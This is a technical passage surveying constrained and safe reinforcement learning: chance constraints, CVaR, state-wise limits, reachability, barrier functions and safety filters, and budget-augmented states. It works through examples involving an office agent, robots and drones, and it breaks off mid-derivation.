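A small risk per step can add up to a large risk per episode. If every step carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of episodes contain at least one violation. To keep the risk per episode at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%.

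If violations at different steps aren't independent, the joint risk can lie anywhere between the largest per-step risk and the sum of the per-step risks. Suppose policy A's violation is equally likely to fall at any step. Each step then has a risk of 0.01%, and these risks add up to 10% because no episode has more than one violation. Suppose policy B opens its hundred files at the same hundred steps in every bad episode. Each of those steps has a risk of 0.1%, and the joint risk is also 0.1% because the violations all occur in the same episodes. Policy A would therefore meet a per-step limit of 0.05% and policy B would fail it, even though policy A commits violations in a hundred times as many episodes. Policy D always commits a violation at step 600, so it fails any per-step limit below 100%.

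### Limiting the cost of a single decision

A per-step chance constraint makes most sense when no decision affects the next case, as when a doctor chooses a dose for one patient after another. In this kind of problem, called a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information about each case, acts once and observes the result.

Many safe bandit algorithms keep the expected cost of each decision below a threshold τ. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead limit the realised cost, meaning the cost that actually occurs:

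P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here Cₜ is the cost of a single round, such as the toxicity one patient experiences. In their model a larger dose raises both the average toxicity and its spread. Let g, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the dose's effect, m the patient's expected toxicity at full strength, and κ a measure of the noise, equal to the standard deviation if the noise is normal. A dose meets the limit if

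g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

If a patient has m = 0.5 and κ = 0.25, and the threshold is 0.5, a limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose. Half of such patients would then exceed the threshold if the noise is symmetric. With δ = 1%, the realised-cost condition reduces g to about 0.40. This is somewhat cautious because the formula assumes only a bound on the noise. If the doctor knew that the noise was normal, reducing g to 0.46 would be enough.

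The algorithm has to learn the expected toxicity and benefit as it goes. It uses the highest toxicity that is plausible given the data, which shrinks the range of permitted doses, and the highest plausible benefit, which leads it to try large doses within that range. Across ten thresholds, it exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a baseline that limits only expected cost. The size of the gap is unsurprising because the baseline isn't designed to control individual outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano also don't compare the two methods' rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much benefit is lost in exchange for the extra safety.

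A 0.02% risk per round still gives an 18% chance of exceeding the limit at least once over 1,000 independent rounds. That may be acceptable when each round is a different patient. The office agent's 1,000 steps belong to a single task, so its designer has more reason to limit the joint risk across all of them.

### Replacing a probability with an average

Ono and colleagues' method enforces a joint chance constraint by keeping the expected number of violations, E[N], at or below δ. It relies on the union bound, which here amounts to Markov's inequality with k = 1:

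P(any violation) = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

The bound is exact when no episode has more than one violation, as under policies A, C and D. Under policy B, the expected number of violations is a hundred times the probability of having any. Policy B easily meets a joint limit of 1%, but it would fail a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of violations until its bad episodes became ten times rarer.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward this substitution can lose. If steps are numbered from 0 to T (T = 999 for the office agent), an episode can contain at most T + 1 violations, so a policy with a joint risk of δ averages at most δ(T + 1) violations. Raising the budget on expected violations from δ to δ(T + 1) would therefore admit every policy that meets the joint limit. If λ is the multiplier under the stricter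 budget, the extra δT can add at most λδT in reward. The result assumes that the network can represent any policy. At δ = 0 the two limits permit the same policies, but for small positive δ the loss also depends on λ, which can rise as the budget shrinks.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) builds the allowance δ into the cost function. An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. For the office agent with δ = 1%, those costs are 0.99999 and −0.00001. An episode with no violations totals −0.01 and an episode with one violation totals 0.99, so the expected total is at or below zero only if there is at most one violation per hundred episodes on average. Any policy that meets this constraint therefore has a joint risk of at most 1%, but policy B shows that a policy can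 have a joint risk of at most 1% and still fail the constraint.

A discount breaks even the one-way implication, because late violations no longer count in full. To restore it, the allowance δ/(T + 1) has to shrink by the factor

(T + 1)γᵀ(1 − γ) / (1 − γᵀ⁺¹).

For episodes of about 1,000 steps, this factor is 0.0004 at γ = 0.99 and 0.95 at γ = 0.9999. Adding up the reduced allowances over the episode shows why it is so small at 0.99. The expected discounted number of violations must be at most δγᵀ, which is δ times the weight of the final step. With δ = 0.01, an agent may commit a violation at the last step in 1% of episodes, but at the first step in only about one episode in 2.3 million. At γ = 0.9999, it may commit one at the first step in 0.9% of episodes. A designer who wants a usable chance constraint from a discounted cost needs a discount factor very close to 1.

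### Testing the substitute on robots

Mestres and colleagues first tried training directly on the joint constraint, which scores each episode only as safe or unsafe. Learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. They then switched to the per-step costs, with γ = 0.99 and a slightly higher cost near the edge of the safe region.

Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, starts from the policy change that ordinary PPO proposes. If estimates of the safety cost and its gradient suggest the change is acceptable, the algorithm makes it. Otherwise it looks for the closest acceptable change. In their theoretical analysis, any excess over the limit during training stays, with high probability, within the bias of those estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more episodes.

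In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl. Each episode lasted ten seconds, or 500 decisions, with an allowed violation risk of 10%. While walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, stay within set angles of tilt and keep its balance. The minimum height for squatting was 0.4 metres, and the maximum height of the base and head for crawling was 0.2 metres. A Crazyflie drone learned to reach changing targets while staying at least 10 centimetres from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. Its episodes had 1,000 decisions and an allowed risk of 5%.

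RSGF-RL kept the humanoid within its limits much more reliably than ordinary PPO, and in walking it eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, with five training runs per method, it was safer than Lagrangian PPO at a similar reward and beat CPO on both safety and reward. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty matched RSGF-RL, but the right penalty varied from task to task. For the drone, PPO still gave up safety for reward despite penalties for approaching obstacles, and raising those penalties made training unstable. The trained policies worked on the physical robots without further training.

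These results support the algorithm more than the probabilistic guarantee. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet their theory's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size, that they have no tight figures for the bias of their estimates, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. Without the tightening factor, their bound on the probability of a violation is δ divided by that factor. This is about 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone, and because both values exceed 1, it guarantees nothing in either case.

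The robots were nevertheless fairly safe, possibly because the algorithm estimated costs from segments of 24 or 32 steps that could begin anywhere in an episode. A violation's weight therefore depended on its place in the segment, so violations late in an episode had far more influence than they have in the formula.

### Why the direct gradient is noisy

An algorithm that trains on the joint probability itself avoids the union bound's waste. It needs to know how a small change to the policy would affect that probability. Write ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) for the change to the network's parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and let G be 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues show that the gradient, for an episode that starts in a safe state, is

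∇P(no violation) = E[G × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

To estimate it, the algorithm runs some episodes, discards the unsafe ones and makes every action in the safe ones more likely. This works poorly early in training, when safe episodes are rare. An office agent with an independent 1% risk of a violation at each step completes only about one episode in 23,000 safely, so the algorithm would discard nearly all of its episodes and learn nothing about safety from them.

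Once most episodes are safe, the problem is instead that every action in a safe episode gets the same credit, whether it avoided a violation or had no bearing on safety, such as opening a calendar. The credit for irrelevant actions would cancel out over infinitely many episodes, but in a finite batch it remains as noise that grows with the number of steps.

Chen and colleagues therefore replace G with a separate weight for each step. The weight is zero if a violation has already happened. Otherwise it is the probability of staying safe until the end, given the current state and action, which a critic can learn to predict. An episode whose first violation is at step 600 now provides information about earlier actions, and each action gets credit for its own effect on future safety. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the new weights varies less from episode to episode than the sum of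 the old ones. The proof leaves out the ∇log π terms that the weights multiply, so the paper presents lower variance in the full gradient as an intuition. The method also depends on the critic predicting small differences in risk over hundreds of steps.

Another option is to give feedback over shorter stretches. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pay the agent a safety bonus at each step only if the last few steps were all safe. With a window of one step, this amounts to limiting the expected number of violations. With a window as long as the episode, the agent receives one bonus at the end if nothing went wrong, which corresponds to the joint constraint. They compared both extremes with a six-step window in six simulated tasks, using episodes of about 200 steps and a target of 95% safe episodes. Each entry below gives the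 reward and the share of safe episodes at the end of training:

| Task | One-step window | Six-step window | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374, 60% | 380, 87% | 3, 61% |
| Ball, circle | 103, 63% | 143, 84% | 18, 81% |
| Ball, reach | 0.9, 66% | 1.5, 80% | −0.7, 76% |
| Car, run | 241, 56% | 230, 88% | 71, 87% |
| Car, circle | 55, 75% | 64, 82% | 27, 96% |
| Car, reach | 1.2, 89% | 1.7, 88% | 0.0, 97% |

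The six-step window beat the one-step window on both measures in four tasks and offered a much better compromise than the whole-episode bonus in most of them. Only the whole-episode bonus reached the 95% target, which it did in two tasks, and it greatly reduced reward there.

The one-step results show the risk of relying on the union bound in practice. The bound guarantees that any policy satisfying the limit on expected violations is safe in at least 95% of episodes, but the trained policies were safe in only 56% to 89%. They did not satisfy the limit, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

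Chen and Paternain present the window as a compromise between the two constraints. As a formal limit, however, the six-step version is mostly stricter than the one-step version, because an isolated violation falls in six windows and counts six times. Its better results therefore probably come from a more useful training signal.

### How bad are the bad episodes?

A joint chance constraint doesn't count violations after the first in an episode. Once the office agent has opened one restricted file, it can open ninety-nine more in the same episode without using any more of its allowance. If a hundred files together are worth 1,500, as in the customer-database example, the agent can open all of them in 1% of episodes and gain an average of 15 per episode. This satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but the agent averages one violation per episode, ten times what the expected-cost budget allowed.

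One remedy is to limit the probability that the total cost reaches a chosen threshold, such as ten files. But this only moves the problem, because an episode that has passed ten files has no reason to stop at eleven. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the total into account. For the worst 1% of episodes, the level α is 0.99, and Chow and colleagues use the formula

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

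The number ν acts as a cut-off between ordinary and bad episodes. The formula adds to ν the average excess cost above it, divided by 1 − α because only that fraction of episodes is in the tail. When α = 0.99, the minimum over ν equals the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes.

For policy A, the best cut-off is 1. No episode exceeds it, so the CVaR is 1. For policy B, the best cut-off is 0, and the CVaR is 0.1/0.01 = 10. Averaging over the worst 1% of policy B's episodes gives the same value, since a tenth of them contain a hundred violations and the rest contain none.

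| Policy | Expected cost | Chance of any violation | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| C | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| D | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Policy B is the only one of the four that satisfies a 1% chance constraint, and the only one that violates a CVaR limit of 1. The chance constraint depends on how often violations occur, while CVaR depends mainly on how severe they are within the tail. CVaR is the same for policies A and D, even though D commits a violation in every episode, because the worst 1% of episodes look the same under both. Neither measure distinguishes policy C from policy A, since both pool all types of task.

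The chance constraint is the better choice if one leaked file is enough to cause serious harm, because the number of bad episodes then matters most. CVaR fits better if a few leaks are manageable but losing a whole database is not. A designer worried about both can impose both constraints. A 1% chance constraint combined with a CVaR limit of 1 rejects all four policies.

CVaR distinguishes policies A and B only when the tail is narrower than the share of episodes in which policy A goes wrong. Over the worst 10% of episodes, both policies have a CVaR of 1. Over the worst 0.1%, policy A's CVaR is still 1, while policy B's is 100.

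This becomes a serious limitation for very safe agents. If fewer than 1% of episodes contain any violation, the cut-off is 0 and the CVaR is a hundred times the expected cost. A policy with one violation in 0.1% of episodes and a policy with a hundred in 0.001% of episodes both have a CVaR of 0.1. A CVaR limit is then equivalent to an expected-cost limit with a budget one hundredth the size, and it again fails to distinguish isolated violations from clustered ones.

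CVaR is also harder to train on than an average. A further violation adds to the excess only if the episode's total cost has already passed ν, so Chow and colleagues add a running record of the cost to the state. The algorithm must also sample enough bad episodes to estimate their cost. A batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none of policy B's bad episodes, in which case the policy's estimated CVaR is zero.

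## What does a constraint on every state require?

Chance and CVaR constraints apply to whole episodes, but some safety rules apply at every moment. A self-driving car must keep its distance from other traffic at all times, and a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A per-state constraint expresses such a rule by limiting the cost of each step, cₜ, to a threshold ξ.

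### Three limits with similar names

Researchers use "state-wise" and "instantaneous" for several different limits. The weakest one applies to the expected cost at each time step:

E[cₜ] ≤ ξ for every t.

A much stricter one applies to the actual cost at each step:

P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t.

A third applies to the expected value of the largest cost in an episode:

E[maxₜ cₜ] ≤ ξ.

An example with two states shows how the two limits differ. Suppose that at every step the document in front of the office agent is public with probability 0.99 and restricted with probability 0.01, independently of earlier steps. The agent handles public documents properly but copies every restricted one, at a cost of 1. Its expected cost at each step is 0.01, so it satisfies the first limit at ξ = 0.01 even though it breaks the rule in every restricted state. The first limit averages over the states the agent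 might be in at step t, so the public documents offset the restricted ones. The agent fails the second limit for any ξ up to 0.9999, because its expected largest cost over 1,000 steps equals the chance of meeting at least one restricted document, which is over 99.99%.

When every cost is 0 or 1, the first limit is equivalent to the per-step chance constraint, and the third is equivalent to the joint chance constraint. These equivalences no longer hold once costs vary in size. When ξ = 0 and costs are non-negative, all three limits permit the same policies, and none of policies A to D satisfies them.

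A paper's description of its constraint can differ from its formal definition. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) write that state-wise constraints require full compliance at each time step. But their formal definition limits the expected cost of each step, and their algorithm limits the expected value of the largest cost.

### Harmless now, with no safe way on

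Even the strictest of these limits is hard to meet by looking only at the current cost. For example, a car on a single-lane road is moving at 30 metres per second towards an obstacle 50 metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it by at most 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 75 metres to stop. Its cost is still zero because it has hit nothing, but it will crash in about two seconds whatever the driver does.

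Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states "safe-yet-infeasible" and point out that they can go unnoticed in training data. When engineers record a real robot, someone stops it just before a collision. The recording therefore ends in a state with no cost, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

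The office agent can get into the same position if it starts a script that copies every file in a folder, including restricted ones, and has no permission to stop it. The agent's cost stays at zero until the script reaches the first restricted file.

### The set of states from which safety can last

Let h(s) measure the violation in state s, so that h(s) ≤ 0 is acceptable and h(s) > 0 is not. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never reaches a violation. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy never does. To find it, they use a value function for the worst future violation, an idea from a branch of control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

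V(s) = min over policies of maxₜ h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s.

A state belongs to the largest feasible set exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. An ordinary cost critic adds the current cost to the expected future cost, whereas this function takes the larger of the present and future violations:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) },

where s′ is the next state.

Take a wheeled robot near a steep ramp that leads down into a pool. On the platform it can stay put or drive to the edge, and at the edge it can back up or go on. Once on the ramp it can only roll down. Let h be minus the rough distance to the water in metres, and 1 in the pool. Starting from the guess V = h, two sweeps of the update give the answer:

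| State | Possible next states | h | After one sweep | After two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Platform, edge | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Edge | Platform, upper ramp | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Upper ramp | Lower ramp | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Lower ramp | Pool | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool | Pool | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first sweep, the lower ramp gets max{−1, 1} = 1 because the pool comes next. The upper ramp gets max{−2, −1} = −1 because the initial guess for the lower ramp was still −1, and it turns positive one sweep later. Both ramp states are dry, but neither is feasible. The platform and the edge are feasible, and safety determines the robot's move only at the edge. On the platform, the robot can do whatever its task calls for.

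A policy that always drives forward has a value of 1 in all five states, so its feasible set is empty. According to *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy's feasible set typically starts small and expands during training towards that of the optimal policy.

Learning algorithms usually add a discount to this update to make it a contraction:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }.

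The discount can again hide late violations. Suppose h is −1 in every acceptable state and 1 in a violation. A state from which a violation is certain in k steps has the value 2γᵏ − 1, which at γ = 0.99 drops below zero once k reaches 69. If the office agent starts its unstoppable script at step 100 and the script opens a restricted file at step 600, the state at step 100 counts as feasible. Xue and colleagues' proof that infeasible states get positive values therefore holds only when γ is large enough.

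### Training on the worst future state

Yu and colleagues' method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), maximises reward while requiring the policy's own worst future violation to be at most zero from every feasible starting state. Each starting state has its own constraint, so a network learns a separate multiplier λ(s) for each. In states where no policy can meet the constraint, λ(s) would grow without bound, so Yu and colleagues cap it at a high value. The agent then makes the violation in those states as small as it can.

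The designer must supply h but needs no model of the environment. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. Under this and some technical assumptions, training converges to a locally optimal policy that satisfies the constraint. The guarantee covers only the finished policy. Early in training, RCRL tends to violate the constraint more because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

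Yu and colleagues first tested RCRL on a problem where the exact feasible set is known. An object moves along a line, accelerates by at most 0.5, and must keep its position and velocity between −5 and 5. At speed v it needs a distance of v² to stop, so at position 4 it can stop in time if it is moving outwards at speed 1, but not at speed 2. The learned feasible set closely matched the exact one. In another test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, which made perfect tracking impossible. Averaged over five training runs, RCRL ended with no violations and tracked the circle closely within the height range. Lagrangian training and a fixed penalty earned more reward by leaving that range.

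RCRL learns what is dangerous by failing during training, so it is unsuitable where even those failures are unacceptable. For datasets with few or no violations, Xue and colleagues have a language model write a cautious cost function from a plain-language description of the rule. They then use a dynamics model learned from the same data to simulate what would have happened after the recordings end. This reduced violations on simulated robot tasks, but it relies on the description and the learned model to capture the hazards. If either misses one, the agent has no recorded accident to learn from.

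### Turning a maximum into a sum

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, state-wise constrained policy optimisation (SCPO), avoids the special value function. It adds the largest cost so far, M, to the state and charges the agent only when a new cost exceeds it:

Dₜ = max{ cₜ − Mₜ, 0 }.

If an episode's costs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the running maximum starts at zero and rises by 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. These increases add up to 0.5, the largest cost, so an update like CPO's can limit the expected largest cost by limiting their expected sum.

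SCPO requires no prior knowledge of the dynamics. Its theory bounds the expected largest cost after each update, so the bound applies during training as well as to the final policy. But the bound has an error term that grows with the length of the episode, and because it limits an expectation, some episodes may still exceed the limit. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee hard per-step safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. A successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), aims to satisfy the limit with high probability instead of in expectation.

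### Barrier functions and filters

Engineers who do know the dynamics can use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach a violation. The version that Yu and colleagues used as a baseline requires

ḣ(s) + μh(s) ≤ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and μ lies between 0 and 1. If h is minus the distance to an obstacle, a car may approach at no more than μ times that distance per second. The permitted speed shrinks with the gap, so the car never arrives.

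The car must be able to brake hard enough to follow this rule. If it can slow by 6 metres per second each second and first sees obstacles at 100 metres, μ can be at most about 0.24. The rule then allows only 2.4 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres, although the car could stop from nearly 11. A badly chosen function fails, and a simple valid one rules out many safe states. In the drone test, the barrier method committed no violations, but the drone flew only horizontally because the method treated any vertical speed as unsafe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, presents learning the largest feasible set as a way to avoid ruling out so many safe states.

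A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and, if necessary, replaces it with a nearby acceptable one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* builds this replacement step into the policy network as a layer, so training accounts for it. The method assumes deterministic dynamics.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) allows for noise. Its filter passes an action only if a backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. The filter needs a model of the dynamics with error bounds that hold everywhere with high probability. Given such a model, the system stays within the safe states for K steps with high probability. K must be finite because unbounded noise can eventually push a system out of any bounded region.

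A filter can protect an agent during training if the filter's model is good enough from the start. Zhao and colleagues object that filters built on learned safety critics let violations through whenever the critic is wrong. An agent may also come to depend on its filter. The algorithm in *Learn With Imagination* (2023) uses a filter to block unsafe actions during training, but also limits the "imaginary" violations that would have occurred without it, so that the finished policy can work without the filter.

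### Limits that change from step to step

A speed limit varies along the road, and a driver may learn of a change only at the sign. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, formulate the generalised safe exploration problem with a threshold bₜ that the agent learns at step t:

P(cₜ ≤ bₜ) = 1 for every t, including during training.

With a suitable bₜ, this also covers an almost-sure limit on an episode's total cost.

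The MASE algorithm estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error, and permits an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within bₜ. If bₜ is 0.4, an action with an estimated cost of 0.2 and a margin of 0.3 is not allowed. Once more data have cut the margin to 0.1, the agent may take it. If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop, which returns it to the starting state, and MASE penalizes the action that led to the stop. The penalty grows as the margins shrink, so it is larger when the agent enters a state it knows has no safe action than when it stops because its estimates are uncertain.

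MASE guarantees that, with high probability, the agent never breaks a limit, even while it learns. In experiments on grid worlds and Safety Gym, it broke none. The guarantee assumes margins that hold for all states and actions at once, an optimal policy that stays a little below every limit, and an emergency stop that works from any state. Much of the guarantee depends on the last assumption, which rules out states with no safe action. The car 50 metres from the obstacle is in such a state. The office agent might stop safely by handing its task to a person, but only before it sends a confidential file.

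### Peak costs when the simulator is wrong

Policies are often trained in simulation, and one that stays within a limit there may exceed it in the real world. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the worst peak cost over all environments close to the simulated one. It also shows that Lagrangian methods like RCRL can go wrong even when the simulator is perfect.

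In one example, an agent can stop at each step, which earns 4, has no cost and ends the episode, or continue, which earns 8 and has a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on the peak cost is 0.4. An agent that stops with probability p at each step has an expected peak cost of (1 − p)/2, so it meets the limit on average if p is at least 0.2. Its expected discounted reward is highest at p = 0.2, where it is 25.7, but 80% of episodes then begin with a cost of 0.5, which is over the limit. If the limit applied to every episode, the agent would have to stop at once and earn 4.

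No penalty weight leads to p = 0.2. Continuing for ever earns 80, stopping at once earns 4, and at every weight at least one of these scores better than anything in between. The Lagrangian estimate of the best achievable reward is 64.8, far above 25.7, while in an ordinary CMDP the two figures would normally agree. (The published proof contains sign errors, but the figures hold once they are corrected.)

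The gap depends on the agent having no memory. After the agent first continues, the peak cost is already 0.5, so continuing again can't raise it. A policy that continues at the first step with probability 0.8, and then never stops, has the same expected peak cost of 0.4 and earns exactly 64.8. SCPO's running maximum would give an agent the memory to follow this policy.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' algorithm, RP-CRL, trains on cost when the excess over the limit is larger than a scaled-down reward term, and on reward otherwise. In CartPole, a cart more than 1 unit from the centre had a cost equal to its distance, an early failure had a cost of 10, and the limit was 2. They trained RP-CRL with random changes to gravity (standard deviation 0.5) and tested it with larger ones (2.0). Its peak cost was zero, while a Lagrangian baseline trained without gravity changes exceeded the limit. The limit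 was lenient, since a cart could sit 1.9 units from the centre, well outside the intended safe region, and still comply.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the cost was any motor torque above 0.5 and the limit was 0.1. RP-CRL stayed within the limit under altered gravity and earned the highest reward. But a designer could enforce that limit by capping motor torque, so the task is a weak test of whether a method avoids states from which it can no longer stay safe.

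### Reaching a goal when outcomes are random

A robot that never moves satisfies most per-state constraints. Reach-avoid problems rule out this solution by requiring the agent to reach a target before it enters an unsafe state. In a random environment, the requirement applies to the probability of success. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) defines the reach-avoid set as the starting states from which an agent can succeed within a fixed time with probability greater than p. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) updates an estimate of the success probability at each step, as a critic does for reward, assuming the system eventually reaches either the target or an unsafe state.

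Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, minimise a running cost, such as a warehouse vehicle's battery use, while keeping the success probability at p or above. Their critic gives a discounted lower bound on that probability. For a robot that always succeeds after exactly 200 steps, this bound is only 13% at γ = 0.99. They correct for this by dividing the bound by the average discount in successful episodes. The corrected figure is an estimate with no guarantee, and their algorithm, RAPCPO, doesn't enforce the success requirement at every update.

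RAPCPO was trained with p = 0.5 and reached the target in 78% of episodes with a point robot and 89% with a simulated aircraft, compared with 62% and 74% for an earlier method given the same amount of training. With 10% noise in the actions, it succeeded in 94% of episodes with a hopping robot and 80% with HalfCheetah. At p = 0 the hopping robot barely moved, and at p = 0.8 and above the cost rose sharply for little gain in success.

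Sauté RL and a method that limits CVaR did badly in these tests, often failing to reach the target. Pan and colleagues attribute this to costs that, like energy use, arise at every step. Their budget also contributed, because they set it at RAPCPO's average cost, and keeping every episode under that level is much harder than matching it on average.

### Harm that builds up

Like a joint chance constraint, a limit on the maximum cost does not restrict how often a cost occurs, so costs within the threshold can recur indefinitely. If the office agent may disclose at most one customer record per step, it can disclose 1,000 records in a 1,000-step episode without breaking the limit. It could also reveal a customer's town in one message, their year of birth in the next and their employer in a third, and together these details could identify the person. Lowering the threshold to zero would prevent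 this, but it would also forbid the small disclosures the job requires.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a car whose average speed over a stretch of time exceeds a limit. The violation can't be detected from any single state, so the method labels whole and partial trajectories as safe or unsafe. A designer can also put the history into the state. If the office agent's state includes the number of records disclosed so far, a per-state constraint can forbid the step that takes the count past 50.

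## How does tracking the remaining budget enforce a limit on every episode?

A running count of disclosed records works because the agent can use it to see how much harm it has already done in the current episode. The same method can enforce an almost-sure limit on any total cost, P(C ≤ d) = 1. The agent starts each episode with the budget d, subtracts costs as they occur, and considers the remaining budget, z, when choosing each action.

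The office agent's costs are whole numbers, so a budget of 0.1 in every episode would permit no violations. With a budget of 1, policies A, C and D pass because none of their episodes contains more than one violation. Policy B fails because one episode in a thousand contains a hundred violations.

### Why the agent needs a memory

Suppose the office agent begins a task with a search that half the time exposes a restricted record, which has a cost of 1. Either way, the agent arrives at the same screen. There it can finish the job properly or open a restricted record, which earns an extra reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The budget is 1 per episode.

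A memoryless policy sees only the screen, so it can't tell whether the search exposed anything. Say it opens the record half the time. A budget-aware policy opens the record only if the search cost nothing. The two policies produce these episodes:

| Search | Agent's choice | Total cost | Memoryless | Budget-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes nothing | Finish properly | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Exposes nothing | Open the record | 1 | 25% | 50% |
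| Exposes a record | Finish properly | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Exposes a record | Open the record | 2 | 25% | 0% |

Both policies have an average cost of 1 and an average extra reward of 0.5, but the memoryless policy exceeds the budget in 25% of episodes and the budget-aware policy never does. Both open the record on half of their visits to the screen, so they have the same occupancy measure, and any limit on expected cost allows both or neither. The only memoryless policy that never exceeds the budget is the one that never opens the record, and it earns no extra reward.

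In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove the general point with an even smaller problem. An agent repeatedly chooses between left, which earns 1 and does one unit of damage, and right, which ends the episode. If the limit is five units in every episode, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. A memoryless policy with any chance of going left will sometimes go left six times in a row, so the only safe one goes right immediately and earns nothing. If the limit of five applies only to the average, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6. It does five units of damage on average, but more than five in about a third of its episodes.

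A policy needs memory only when the limit applies to each episode. For a limit on expected cost, Altman's theory guarantees that some memoryless policy matches the expected reward of any policy with memory.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can take either of two routes through a hazardous area. The routes cross halfway. Suppose the robot may spend at most ten seconds in the area, and the first route takes seven seconds before the crossing and two after it, while the second takes two before and seven after. Either route takes nine seconds, but switching from the first to the second at the crossing takes 14. The robot therefore has to remember at the crossing which route it took to get there. The paper argues that this memory is often crucial under average limits too. Given Altman's result, the benefit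 under average limits presumably comes from easier training rather than a better optimum.

### From one total to a limit at every step

If costs are never negative, the total so far can only stay the same or rise. An episode that ends within its budget was therefore within it at every earlier step, and an episode that goes over can't come back. A single limit on the total is thus equivalent to a limit at every step:

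c₀ + c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ d for every t.

When costs can be negative, such as the credit for reporting a phishing email, meeting the budget at the end of an episode no longer guarantees meeting it at every step. For example, a total cost that rises to 1 and later returns to zero exceeds a zero budget during the episode but meets it at the end.

Wachi and colleagues turn the running limit into a per-state constraint. Let zₜ be the budget that remains at the start of step t. The total stays within d exactly when

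cₜ ≤ zₜ for every t.

An almost-sure limit on an episode's total is therefore an almost-sure limit on each step, with the remaining budget as the threshold. The agent can calculate this threshold from what has happened so far in the episode. The generalised safe exploration problem allows the threshold to change from step to step, so it also covers limits on a total.

The version for expectations is less useful because it only compares averages over all the episodes a policy can produce: E[cₜ] ≤ E[zₜ]. In the search example, the remaining budget at the screen is either 1 or 0, and its average is 0.5. The memoryless and budget-aware policies both have an expected cost of 0.5 at that step, so both pass. Under the almost-sure version, the threshold is 1 after a clean search and 0 after an exposure, so the memoryless policy fails.

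The expected threshold also depends on the policy. Suppose the limit on expected total cost is d = 0.1 and each violation costs 1. One policy commits a single violation at the first step in 10% of episodes, and another does so at the last step in 10% of episodes. Both satisfy the limit. Fixed per-step limits that allow both policies must allow an expected cost of 0.1 at the first step and 0.1 at the last. They therefore also allow a policy that takes both risks and has an expected total cost of 0.2. The rewriting is algebraically valid, but it doesn't replace the expected-cost limit with per-step limits that a designer could set before training.

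### Putting the budget into the state

Sootla and colleagues built Sauté RL on the running limit. Their derivation allows for a discount factor γ on the safety cost. Before step t, the unspent part of the budget is d − Σ γᵏcₖ, summed over the earlier steps k. Updating this quantity directly means subtracting γᵗcₜ, so the agent would have to know the time. Dividing the unspent part by γᵗ solves this. The scaled budget follows the same rule at every step:

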